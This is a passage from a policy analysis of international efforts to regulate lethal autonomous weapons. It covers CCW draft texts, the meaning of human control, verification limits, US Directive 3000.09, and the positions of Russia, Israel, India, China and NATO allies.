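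A common minimum can also make it unnecessary to settle some disagreements. French and American officers interpret a white flag differently, but if an autonomous weapon may not target people, nobody has to program either interpretation into it. The rule would not cover the shared decision-support software in the trench case, so the two officers would still disagree about the list.

The minimum is also not neutral between ethical views. A government might sincerely believe that a well-tested machine would kill fewer civilians than frightened conscripts would. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would oblige it to fight in a way it considers worse. The ICRC replies that promoters of new weapons often promise precision, while the most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation. This is a fair reason for scepticism but not a conclusive one, because the devastation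 may have resulted more from commanders' choice of targets than from how their weapons found them.

A minimum rule that every state would accept might change very little. Human Rights Watch complained that the first five paragraphs of the draft's section on prohibitions and duties largely repeated existing law. The ban on targeting people would add much more, but states' ethical views conflict most directly over it.

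### Whether "human control" has an agreed meaning

Critics say that a treaty cannot require human control when nobody agrees what it is. Human Rights Watch replies that the content matters more than the label. In its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty points to a paragraph of the July 2026 draft that divides human control into a responsible chain of command, operational limits, human authority over changes to targets, and the ability to switch the weapon off. The 42 parties that endorsed the draft in 2025 saw "growing convergence" on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

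The phrase's position also matters. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which covers the talks for disarmament campaigners, records that the chair moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the one on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move makes it read more like a new obligation and less like a reminder of an old one.

This gives the phrase some meaning, since a weapon that runs for a month, attacks any vehicle and cannot be recalled would fail on almost any reading. But the draft contains no numbers, so one state could limit its drone to 30 minutes and another to 30 days, and both could say they had restricted the duration. The law of war functions with general words like "feasible" and "excessive", but supporters want this treaty because states read such words differently.

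The Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty banning weapons that scatter many small bomblets, is more exact. It exempts a weapon only if, among other conditions, the weapon contains fewer than ten submunitions, each of which can detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Negotiators would struggle to find such a figure for autonomous weapons, because a six-hour limit may be safe over open sea but reckless near a town.

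### Whether a treaty can work without the main military powers

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons cite the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as precedents, although the United States, Russia and China never joined either. CCW parties adopted restrictions on landmines in 1980 and tightened them in 1996. In 1997 a large majority of states decided that this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines altogether. States that joined the ban had to give up their own mines, whether or not the major powers did the same. The ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since then.

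The more recent record is worse. A July 2026 working paper for the review conference of the Convention on Cluster Munitions says that the treaty has strengthened the norm against these weapons, but that states are joining more slowly, Lithuania has withdrawn, and continued use by states outside the treaty has caused new civilian casualties. In 2025 Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland also gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. States evidently find it harder to keep a ban when a neighbour that never accepted it looks ready to attack.

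Autonomous weapons may be harder to give up than mines. Jamming makes a drone that needs no radio link more valuable, and an army short of soldiers has an obvious reason to want machines that can fight without operators. The ICRC prefers to cite blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before anyone used them widely. But it acknowledges that full compliance was possible because nobody had yet fielded them, and it says that autonomous weapons are already in use. The precedent fits weapons that target people somewhat better than autonomous weapons in general, though perhaps not for long, since Løvold mentions reports in 2026 of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

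Stop Killer Robots would go ahead without the unwilling states. It points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties, at least 65, can call a negotiating conference open to every country. Others would negotiate outside the CCW, as the states behind the cluster-munitions treaty did in the Oslo Process. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says committed states are increasingly prepared to do this if the CCW remains blocked.

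A treaty made that way could be stronger, because Russia and the United States could not veto its wording. But it would appeal less to governments that mainly want their rivals bound. Pakistan and India both stayed out of the landmine and cluster-munitions treaties. Pakistan supports a protocol in Geneva, where India also has a seat, but it may not support a treaty that India ignores. States that would join regardless would get more modest benefits: common rules for joint operations, a standard for their own suppliers, and some pressure on outsiders.

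### What inspectors could and could not check

Suppose inspectors visit a drone unit on Monday and see that every drone needs an operator to confirm its target. On Tuesday a technician installs an update that confirms targets automatically. The drones look the same because their camera, motor and warhead haven't changed. Opponents of a treaty can reasonably ask how anyone would detect the update.

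An inspector can tell from the hardware whether a weapon has a radio link, a self-destruct mechanism or an anti-armour warhead. A weapon that cannot receive a signal after launch cannot be switched off remotely. But the camera and processor that help a human pilot steer a drone can also let software choose targets, so inspectors would learn little about autonomy by counting drones. Verifying the destruction of landmines was easier, because a destroyed mine cannot be restored by reinstalling software.

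She would learn more from paperwork. She could ask for legal reviews, test results, training manuals and the orders that limit how long and where a weapon may operate. She could also take a digital fingerprint of the software, a short string of characters computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters the file. If the software on a drone in the field has the same fingerprint as the version the lawyers reviewed, the two are almost certainly identical. The match would not show what the software does or whether a different version was installed after she left. States would also be reluctant to hand over the software's code, since an enemy who obtained it could look for ways to fool the weapon.

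An inspector could test the drone's behaviour by placing dummy tanks and mannequins in front of it. If it attacked a mannequin without an operator's order, she would have found a breach of a ban on targeting people. But if it ignored every mannequin, she would know only how it behaved that day, because a date or a coded message might switch it to a different mode.

After a strike, investigators could examine wreckage and compare the time of the attack with a record of the operator's commands. Tamper-resistant logs would make this much easier, but the state under suspicion would normally hold them. Outsiders might notice that drones kept hitting people in an area where jamming had cut every radio link. Even this could mislead them, since an operator could have locked a drone on to a particular soldier before the link failed.

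Supporters can answer that much of the law of war works without advance inspection. The landmine treaty relies mostly on states' own reports, with fact-finding missions as a backup. A binding rule would still influence what ministries order and what officers teach, and it would give an engineer legal grounds to refuse to write a software update that would break it. The December 2025 draft follows this model, relying on national legal reviews, national investigations and a voluntary exchange of practices, with a fresh review after significant modifications. A government that intends to keep the rule can work with these measures, but one that fears its rival's next update would probably want proof, and the draft gives it no right to inspect.

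## The case for relying on existing law and national judgement

Governments that resist a treaty argue that the law already forbids unlawful attacks with any weapon, and that each state should decide how its own forces comply. At the November 2026 conference, big arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the binding rules that around 100 countries wanted, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia said that humanitarian law already governs these weapons and raised procedural objections, according to the legal news service Jurist.

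### One law for every weapon

The law of war mostly regulates attacks, whatever weapon the attacker uses. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that this law applies to all kinds of weapons, including future ones. A commander who launches a drone knowing that it cannot distinguish an ambulance from an armoured vehicle breaks the law, just as she would by shelling a hospital.

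General rules can also become more demanding as technology improves, because better cameras make more precautions feasible. A treaty that listed the required checks might continue to require only what was feasible when it was written.

Supporters of a treaty point out that states banned poison gas and blinding lasers even though the general law already applied to them. Their opponents can answer that those weapons cause a characteristic injury, while autonomy is only a way of directing a weapon, and a warhead does the same damage whether a person or a machine aims it. But this answer doesn't work for anti-personnel mines, which most states banned largely because the victim sets them off. A drone that attacks anyone who matches a profile has a similar defect.

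### What the American directive requires

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which defines them much as the Geneva draft does. The directive bans no particular weapon, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense, a defence news site, when the current version appeared in January 2023. It sets conditions, chiefly that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

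"Judgment" is looser than "control". A person can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to send a weapon, without steering it or approving each target. What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. A ship's captain might satisfy the directive by switching a missile-defence gun to automatic when missiles are seconds away. For a drone searching a town, officials might require an operator to confirm every target, but the directive's wording does not oblige them to.

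The Pentagon has sometimes described the directive as stricter than it is. It told NOTUS, for the article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. People usually take that phrase to mean a human approves each attack, but the directive allows weapons that attack without such approval. The statement is therefore true only if launching the weapon counts as being in the loop.

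Senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development starts and again before troops receive it. The top officials responsible for policy and technology give the first approval together with the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a similar group gives the second. Developers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. Lawyers review it separately.

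According to the defence website War on the Rocks, weapons exempt from the senior review include non-lethal systems and systems that defend bases and ships, which have existed for decades. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

A Pentagon official confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that by 2022, ten years after the first version, no part of the department had triggered the full review. The armed forces may not have wanted a weapon that required it, the prospect of a review may have discouraged them, or they may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. Whatever the reason, the process still had no record of approvals or rejections.

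### American policy since January 2025

The Trump administration has not abolished the directive, but it has changed the Pentagon's aims. The Biden administration stressed testing and international leadership, and in 2023 it launched a non-binding political declaration on responsible military AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force. It covers battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the department, quoted in Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, 2026). Under the strategy, the department must also treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In the threshold formula, this raises M, the harm from a missed threat, for the whole department.

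The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, says that earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy" on AI. It tells agencies to adopt the most advanced models without delay, but also requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and holds commanders accountable for lawful use. Another clause would prevent any supplier from disabling a system that troops depend on, which is relevant to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

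The memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for updating Directive 3000.09. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or leave commanders less room for judgement. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays *The Washington Post*. The 2023 text therefore seems to be the latest public one.

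The Pentagon is reorganising around these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo's mission statement focuses on building unmanned systems quickly and cheaply enough to win "the cost exchange", meaning that a cheap drone should destroy something much more expensive.

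Congress, however, may write the review process into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would do so and spell out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also set up a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

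The House committee's version is less detailed on safeguards but would extend the directive to mission planning, including some decision-support software. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that extension a "big change". In the summer, neither version was certain to become law.

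### Russia's objection to outside limits

Russia opposes both a binding treaty and a moratorium. Jurist reports that in November 2026 its diplomats cited a 2024 working paper, which argued that the Geneva talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and proceed by consensus. Russia accepts that humans should keep control of weapons, but holds that each state should choose the form of that control. It has long criticised the phrase "meaningful human control" for politicising the discussion.

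The argument is based on sovereignty. A government is responsible to its own people for their survival, and the states that want tighter limits may not face the same enemies. Under the consensus rule, a majority of those states cannot impose obligations on a state that thinks they would weaken its defence. Small countries sometimes value this protection too.

Russia's proposed definition would keep any limits narrow. It covers fully autonomous unmanned systems "other than ordnance" (munitions such as bombs and shells). A drone that returns to base after dropping a bomb could fall within this definition, while one that hunts for a target and explodes on it might count as a munition and be excluded, even though the danger to people below is much the same.

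The war in Ukraine gives Russia a practical reason to avoid committing to new limits on autonomous weapons. Drones account for an estimated 70 to 80 per cent of casualties there, according to Grantland and colleagues. Russian units use a program called Glaz to extract coordinates from drone video and another called Groza to calculate artillery fire. Both assist human operators, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover them. But by 2025 Russia was also collecting video, telemetry and strike results on a large scale, and engineers could use such data to train weapons that need no operator.

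Leaving the form of control to each state is a problem because nearly any form would then qualify. A government might launch a drone that operates for a week and call the launch order human control, and others would have no agreed standard by which to object.

### Israel and the responsibility of commanders

Israel puts more weight on the people who use a weapon. Its delegates have argued in Geneva that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans exercise judgement at several stages, from design and testing to mission planning. On this view, a commander who decides to use a weapon remains responsible for using it lawfully, however much the machine does afterwards. Israel has also argued that autonomy can make attacks more accurate.

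One advantage of this position is that officers cannot excuse themselves by blaming software they chose to rely on. Soldiers and lawyers also know how to apply the principle, since armies have long held commanders responsible for weapons and subordinates they cannot watch constantly.

However, a commander can be responsible for a decision without having the time or information to make it well. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in April 2024 that officers using Lavender, software that rated people in Gaza as possible militants, sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools that help analysts. If the magazine is right, a human was responsible for each strike but sometimes had time to check very little.

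Lavender is decision-support software, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered it either. The case is evidence against relying on an officer's approval alone, and so against both Israel's view and some versions of the treaty.

### Where India stands

India is closer to the opponents of a treaty than to its supporters, although it was not among the three states that Reuters named in November 2026. In 2023 India and Russia both voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. India has called a binding instrument premature, partly because states have not agreed what a lethal autonomous weapon is. It wants discussions to remain in the CCW, where an Indian ambassador chaired the Geneva expert group in 2017 and 2018.

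India's preference differs from Russia's refusal because calling a treaty "premature" leaves open the possibility of one later. India has taken part in the Geneva talks throughout, and has warned against stigmatising technology that has civilian uses or widening the gap between countries that have it and countries that don't. The consensus rule gives India a veto, which probably matters to its government because its rival Pakistan is pressing for a protocol.

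### Whether autonomy would spare civilians

The humanitarian argument against a ban is that machines might make fewer terrible mistakes than people. The June memorandum claims that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". According to an American working paper submitted in Geneva in 2018, autonomous functions can disarm a munition that has missed its target, improve estimates of what a strike will do, guide a weapon more accurately, and reduce the need to fire at once in self-defence.

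The formula for the engagement threshold helps to explain the point about self-defence. Suppose a soldier sees a figure in a doorway who may be about to shoot. The harm of a wrongful attack, W, is 4, and M is also 4 because hesitation could kill the soldier. The threshold is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. If an army sends a replaceable robot instead, hesitation may mean only losing a machine and letting a fighter escape. With M at 0.5, the threshold rises to 4/4.5, or about 0.89. The robot can wait for better evidence even if the army cares no more about civilians than it did before.

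An army may not program the robot to wait before firing, and cheaper attacks may become more frequent. An air force that makes 1,000 strikes with a 10 per cent rate of wrongful attacks can expect 100 wrongful attacks. If autonomy halves the rate to 5 per cent but lets the force make 3,000 strikes, it can expect 150, which puts more civilians in danger even though each strike is less likely to be wrongful. Public evidence does not show which effect is larger in practice, because armed forces rarely publish error rates for comparable missions with and without autonomy.

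People do make mistakes in combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which he commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers. His snipers and machine-gunners both reported enemy movement, and radio intercepts appeared to support their reports. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome.

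Ramos nonetheless opposes handing the decision to a machine in close ground combat. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor. But a child crouching by a city street might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he thinks no amount of data will teach software to judge which. That claim is hard to prove, given how quickly AI has improved, and his own story shows that people misjudge too. Still, it is a reason to demand evidence from city streets before assuming that weapons that work in the air will also work there.

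The precision argument is also a limited objection to the treaty proposals. Commanders could still use software that warns them of civilians under the treaty proposals, so the argument counts mainly against the ban on autonomous weapons that target people. To defeat that ban on humanitarian grounds, a government would need to show that such weapons spare civilians, and it could start by publishing test results.

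### Definitions that go out of date

A treaty needs to define the technology it regulates, and that technology changes quickly. The 2026 memorandum puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, as CSIS observes, because the government expects a text about autonomy to be out of date within a year. A July 2026 article in Just Security argues that people routinely confuse autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones and with the newer idea of "agentic warfare". If Washington struggles to keep its own definitions current, 128 governments acting by consensus would probably take longer to update theirs.

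The directive's history also supports the case for a treaty. Its core definition of an autonomous weapon has barely changed since 2012, and it covers a drone running a modern neural network as easily as an older missile because it describes what the weapon does rather than how its software works. Treaty drafters can define weapons the same way and put details that date quickly, such as testing methods, in an annex that is easier to amend. The boundary with decision-support software will still be hard to draw, but domestic law has the same problem.

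### Law-abiding states and cheats

The fear of cheating is more serious. The June memorandum accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If the United States accepted a limit and a rival secretly ignored it, American forces could face weapons that still work when jammed, while their own cannot act without a signal. Inspectors might never notice the violation, as the earlier example of the Monday visit showed.

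Treaty law makes the risk greater. A state can normally suspend a treaty when another party commits a serious breach, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties doesn't allow this for provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. A state that withdraws from the CCW also remains bound for a year, or until the war is over if it is at war when the year ends. A government that expects its enemy to cheat therefore has reason to be careful about what it signs.

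A state loses a real advantage by joining a treaty only where the treaty forbids something the state would otherwise do. A state that already tests its weapons, limits their missions and trains their operators gives up little by promising to continue.

American conduct in September 2026 is hard to explain on this basis alone. US and Russian diplomats had several safeguards cut from the non-binding Geneva draft, and some of these resembled requirements in the Pentagon's own directive, according to Tan. The US government may object to making its national policy an international obligation, which foreign courts and governments would interpret. It may also expect its revised directive to drop the same requirements. The revised text, once public, should help show whether that is part of the explanation.

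### What a national weapon review can establish

Relying on existing law depends heavily on weapon reviews, in which government lawyers decide before a weapon enters service whether forces could use it lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the protocol's parties to review every new weapon, but researchers have identified a regular procedure in only a small minority of them. Among the four states discussed here, only Russia is a party. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of national policy.

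Even a careful review has a limited scope. American lawyers ask whether the weapon is banned by a specific rule, is inherently indiscriminate, or is designed to cause needless suffering. The rifle-hunting drone might pass, because a commander could use it lawfully on an island where everyone was an enemy soldier. Another commander who wanted to send it over a town would still have to judge for herself whether that was lawful, possibly with little understanding of how the lawyers tested it.

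Other governments seldom see the results of a state's Article 36 weapons reviews. The article does not require publication, and a full report could reveal how to fool a weapon's sensors. This secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents rivals from telling a rigorous review from a cursory one. States could publish their procedures and legal standards without disclosing sensor performance, and several already do. They could also say what kind of software update triggers a new review.

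National oversight also depends on money and political support. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that autonomous systems work as expected against a capable enemy. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

### How much human involvement is enough

The general rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions do not specify how much a human must do. An officer who approves 300 targets in a ten-hour shift has, on average, two minutes for each. Whether that is enough depends on what the officer can check in that time, and no rule settles this in advance. Witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans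 can authenticate, critics warn*).

American officials reasonably reply that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. A rule that gave a person two minutes to consider each incoming missile would leave a ship unable to defend itself in time. The treaty's supporters would face the same difficulty, because their phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is nearly as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

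But the Senate draft shows that legislators can make such a phrase more definite without setting one number for every case. It would require a way to stop the weapon and a record of why the weapon selected its target. Both requirements could apply to a ship's gun as well as to a drone, and a treaty could include them too. The Pentagon could still object that Congress can correct a bad rule in next year's defence bill, while a mistake in a protocol that needs consensus to amend might last for decades.

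## China's case for banning only a narrow class of weapons

China proposes a treaty ban on some autonomous weapons and would let each country regulate the rest for itself. Its position falls between those of governments that want a broad binding rule and governments that want no new treaty. China's 2022 *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, submitted to the expert group in Geneva, divides these weapons into "unacceptable" ones that states should prohibit and "acceptable" ones that they should regulate.

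### The five criteria

China lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon and suggests banning weapons that have all of them. The table applies these characteristics to the drone that searches a town for anyone holding a rifle, assuming that it carries a small explosive charge, that its operator can recall it by radio, and that its makers froze its software before delivery.

| Criterion | What China means by it | Does the drone meet it? |
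|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill | Yes |
| Full autonomy | No human intervenes or has control during the entire task | Arguably |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect | No |

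Whether the drone is fully autonomous depends on when its "task" begins. Nobody intervenes after the drone arrives over the town, but a human chose the town and launched the drone. If the task includes planning the mission, a human did much of it.

Now suppose the army removes the drone's radio to prevent jamming, and the engineers let its software learn in flight. After an hour the drone starts treating anyone near a rifleman as a target. It now arguably meets four of the criteria, but it still falls outside the ban because it targets a particular kind of person and does not kill regardless of target. The drone could kill a police officer, a farmer with a shotgun and a soldier trying to surrender, and still not count as indiscriminate in this sense.

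The drone would fall within the ban only if its designers removed its ability to choose between targets. Few armies would want a weapon that might attack their own troops, and the rule of distinction already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a lawful target. The proposed ban would therefore prohibit very little that a competent force wants and could lawfully use.

Requiring a weapon to meet all five criteria narrows the ban more than the wording of any single criterion does. If each criterion independently described half of all possible designs, about 3 designs in 100 would meet all five, while 97 in 100 would meet at least one. The ICRC's proposal and the December 2025 draft from Geneva would both prohibit a weapon on the basis of a single characteristic.

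China says its list is "not limited to" these five characteristics and invites more specific tests for autonomy and evolution. If a weapon also had to meet any added criteria, the ban would cover even fewer weapons.

### Weapons that fit neither category

China says that an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but that it is "always under human control", humans can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the law of war. The drone without a radio doesn't fit this description, because nobody can suspend it, but it also doesn't meet all five criteria for an unacceptable weapon. China's paper has no clear rule for such weapons.

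*Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, interprets China's position as allowing any weapon that does not meet all five criteria for a ban to be autonomous, as long as "appropriate" human involvement remains. China would probably apply the scheme that way. Read literally, however, its description of acceptable weapons is stricter than American policy. Humans must be able to suspend such a weapon "at any time", so it could never leave radio range, whereas the Pentagon's directive lets some weapons operate out of contact.

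China proposes that countries choose their own measures for acceptable weapons "based on their own national situation". It recommends rules that vary in strictness by type of weapon, thorough training, and human involvement throughout a weapon's life. Governments would share their experience through case studies and workshops. For nearly every weapon an army might buy, China's position is close to the American and Russian preference for national judgement.

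In the paper, China also asks the expert group to distinguish weapons that attack equipment from weapons that attack people. The ICRC bases a prohibition on that distinction, but China proposes no rule based on it.

China's position leaves the status of decision-support software unclear. China counts observation as part of the "killing chain", yet it gives reconnaissance drones as an example of autonomy that is outside the chain and raises no humanitarian concern. Software that turns a reconnaissance drone's video into a list of targets could count as inside or outside the chain.

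### Equal security and military dominance

China mainly argues that arms control must not leave some countries less secure than others. It wants states to balance "legitimate defense development and humanitarian concerns", and warns that general prohibitions could weaken lawful defence and restrict peaceful uses of the technology. Farms, factories and armies all use cameras, processors and recognition software, so a broad definition of a forbidden weapon might give rich countries another reason to restrict exports. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, calls for an end to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers". The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* describes it as China's first standalone white paper on arms control in two decades.

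Chinese officials also object to the use of AI for military dominance. The South China Morning Post reported that Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, opposed using the technology "to seek absolute military superiority" when he presented a position paper on military AI in 2021. The white paper accuses "a certain country", evidently the United States, of pursuing absolute strategic superiority through more armaments and stronger alliances.

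This concern differs from those that dominate the Geneva talks. Beijing could see an American weapon as a threat if it let US forces win a war over Taiwan with few losses, even if the weapon passed every test, attacked only lawful targets and stopped on command. A ban on targeting people or a more reliable off switch would not address this concern.

"Absolute superiority" has no agreed measure, so any government can describe its own build-up as catching up. China promises in the white paper not to join an AI arms race, but it also plans to develop its forces "in accordance with global military revolution trends". If its rivals' weapons set those trends, following them is hard to tell apart from racing. Qi Haotian, a scholar at Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that neither China nor the United States is willing to appear weak in military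 AI, and that both want to change the status quo in their own favour, not merely preserve it.

The white paper makes humans ultimately responsible for the use of force and requires that they control all relevant weapons "to prevent unauthorized actions". This emphasis differs from that of the ICRC's dignity argument, which concerns the person under attack. If a commander authorises a drone to hunt riflemen, the action is authorised, but a machine still determines whether the riflemen are killed. China separately requires compliance with humanitarian law and argues that military AI should reduce casualties among combatants and civilians.

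### A treaty "when conditions are ripe"

China's support for a binding treaty has varied. In December 2016 it backed a protocol modelled on the ban on blinding lasers. Its April 2018 paper left this out, although its delegation called for a ban a few days later. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, interpreted this as strategic ambiguity and a preference for keeping options open. China's 2022 paper returned to the blinding-laser model, but only for weapons that meet all five criteria.

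In October 2025 Chinese diplomats told the General Assembly's First Committee that they supported negotiating a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", a phrase that sets no date. An agreed definition is probably one of those conditions, since China had called it the key to negotiating any practical controls. If so, countries that want a broader treaty may have to either accept something like China's definition or wait.

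A month later, in a working paper for a meeting of the CCW's parties, China (2025) called the convention the most appropriate forum and asked for "substantive progress as soon as possible". It wanted the parties to decide what to do next at the 2026 review conference but did not ask them to open treaty negotiations there. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, a Chinese arms-control official, told the UN that multilateral arms control needed strengthening, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

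Russia was the most visible opponent at the November conference. It refused the word "negotiate" and reportedly objected to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both disappeared from the text. Løvold blames Russia and the United States for the outcome and does not mention China. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a report in *The Guardian*, also attributes the collapse to Russian objections.

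China accepted the final mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as every party had to. Its acceptance does not show whether it would also have agreed to negotiate a binding protocol, and the parties did much of the drafting in private. The deleted reference to prohibitions and restrictions resembled China's proposal to prohibit some weapons and regulate others, so China had some reason to want it kept. But China also got much of what it had requested in 2025, with further talks in the CCW and a veto over their result.

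### Command in "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers describe their forces' modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation brought vehicles and heavier weapons, and "informatization" connected them through sensors and networks. "Intelligentization" adds AI so that commanders can understand a battle and act faster than the enemy. Qi reports that Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster progress on this, and that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is meant to become a world-class military by mid-century.

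The emphasis on speed is hard to reconcile with close human control. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military writing by the American analyst Elsa Kania, found that some PLA thinkers expected combat to become too fast for people to follow. If 200 drones were three minutes from a Chinese base, an officer who had to approve every shot would have 0.9 seconds for each drone. She could decide beforehand which airspace to defend and what the guns may fire at, but the software would have to pick the individual targets. China could call this human control because she set the limits and can switch the guns off. The United States treats its own ship defences in much the same way.

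Not all Chinese experts are confident that the technology will work. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts worried about technical obstacles, including poor data and weak networks. Qi accepts that algorithms can help commanders by combining many sources of intelligence, but warns that a high-speed battlefield could get beyond their control or "seduce" them into escalating an isolated incident.

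The PLA's centralised command could affect human control in two ways. Leaders who demand strict obedience may distrust a weapon that behaves unexpectedly and therefore favour tight limits. They may also like software that lets headquarters direct a distant unit without relying on its junior officers. A general in Beijing would then control the attack, but there might be nobody close enough to the target to notice a mistake.

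### Outside criticism and Chinese replies

Most outside critics point to the gap between China's support for a ban and how much its definition would still allow. A study in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*, quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, finds that the definition sets "an extremely high threshold" for regulation. The Lieber Institute also sees gaps in accountability. As a party to Additional Protocol I, China must review new weapons, but outsiders learn little about how it does this.

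The critics have not shown that China is breaking its own proposed rule, which is so narrow that China would have little need to break it. Their stronger point is that China can develop highly autonomous weapons while supporting a ban in Geneva, and that its promises of human control are too general for outsiders to check. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is almost as hard to check, although the Pentagon publishes its approval procedure and Congress can question officials about it.

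Chinese delegates interviewed for the journal study disputed that their definition was narrow. They expected rapid progress to make weapons with no human oversight possible soon, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. AI has since advanced quickly enough to make a weapon that learns on the battlefield a realistic worry, so a ban on such weapons alone could matter. But China's ban would cover only weapons that also kill indiscriminately, and better AI should make weapons more selective, which would move them further outside the ban.

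Qi defends China's position by arguing that Beijing and Washington are closer than their rivalry suggests. He considers their principles for responsible military AI broadly compatible and describes China's approach as the more explicitly regulatory. That is a fair comparison of the official texts, since China proposes at least one treaty prohibition and the United States proposes none, but it is a less convincing account of what each country would stop its own forces from doing.

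Chinese scholars also doubt that China and the United States can agree on much detail yet. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a Tsinghua University collection, Sun Chenghao points to weak trust and the difficulty of verification. He would first extend existing agreements on principle, such as the one on human control of nuclear weapons, rather than rush into substantive military talks. That effort could start in the government dialogue on AI that the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to launch.

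Qi would use such contacts for a narrower purpose, explaining accidents that involve AI. If a Chinese drone suddenly flew at an American ship, Beijing could report when the fault began, whether someone might have fed the drone false signals, and what it was doing to stop other drones from behaving the same way. The two sides would leave blame until later. They could exchange such explanations without agreeing on which weapons are unacceptable, but the American captain would have to believe the message before the drone reached the ship.

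## The allied case for shared principles and separate national rules

NATO members, and partners such as Japan and South Korea, have mostly agreed on general principles for military AI and left each government to apply them under its own law. Allies that expect to fight together need compatible equipment and orders, but they are bound by different treaties and answer to different parliaments and courts. NATO's 32 members decide by consensus, so writing a detailed rule for every weapon could take years. The allied approach lets a country that never allows software to choose a target share a headquarters with one that sometimes does, provided each knows what the other will refuse to do.

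Belgium takes this approach and still wants a treaty, while Britain has emphasised non-binding cooperation. When an MP asked in October 2026 how the British government was working with other countries to regulate military AI, it cited a UN resolution, the REAIM summits and its work with NATO allies (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

### NATO's six principles

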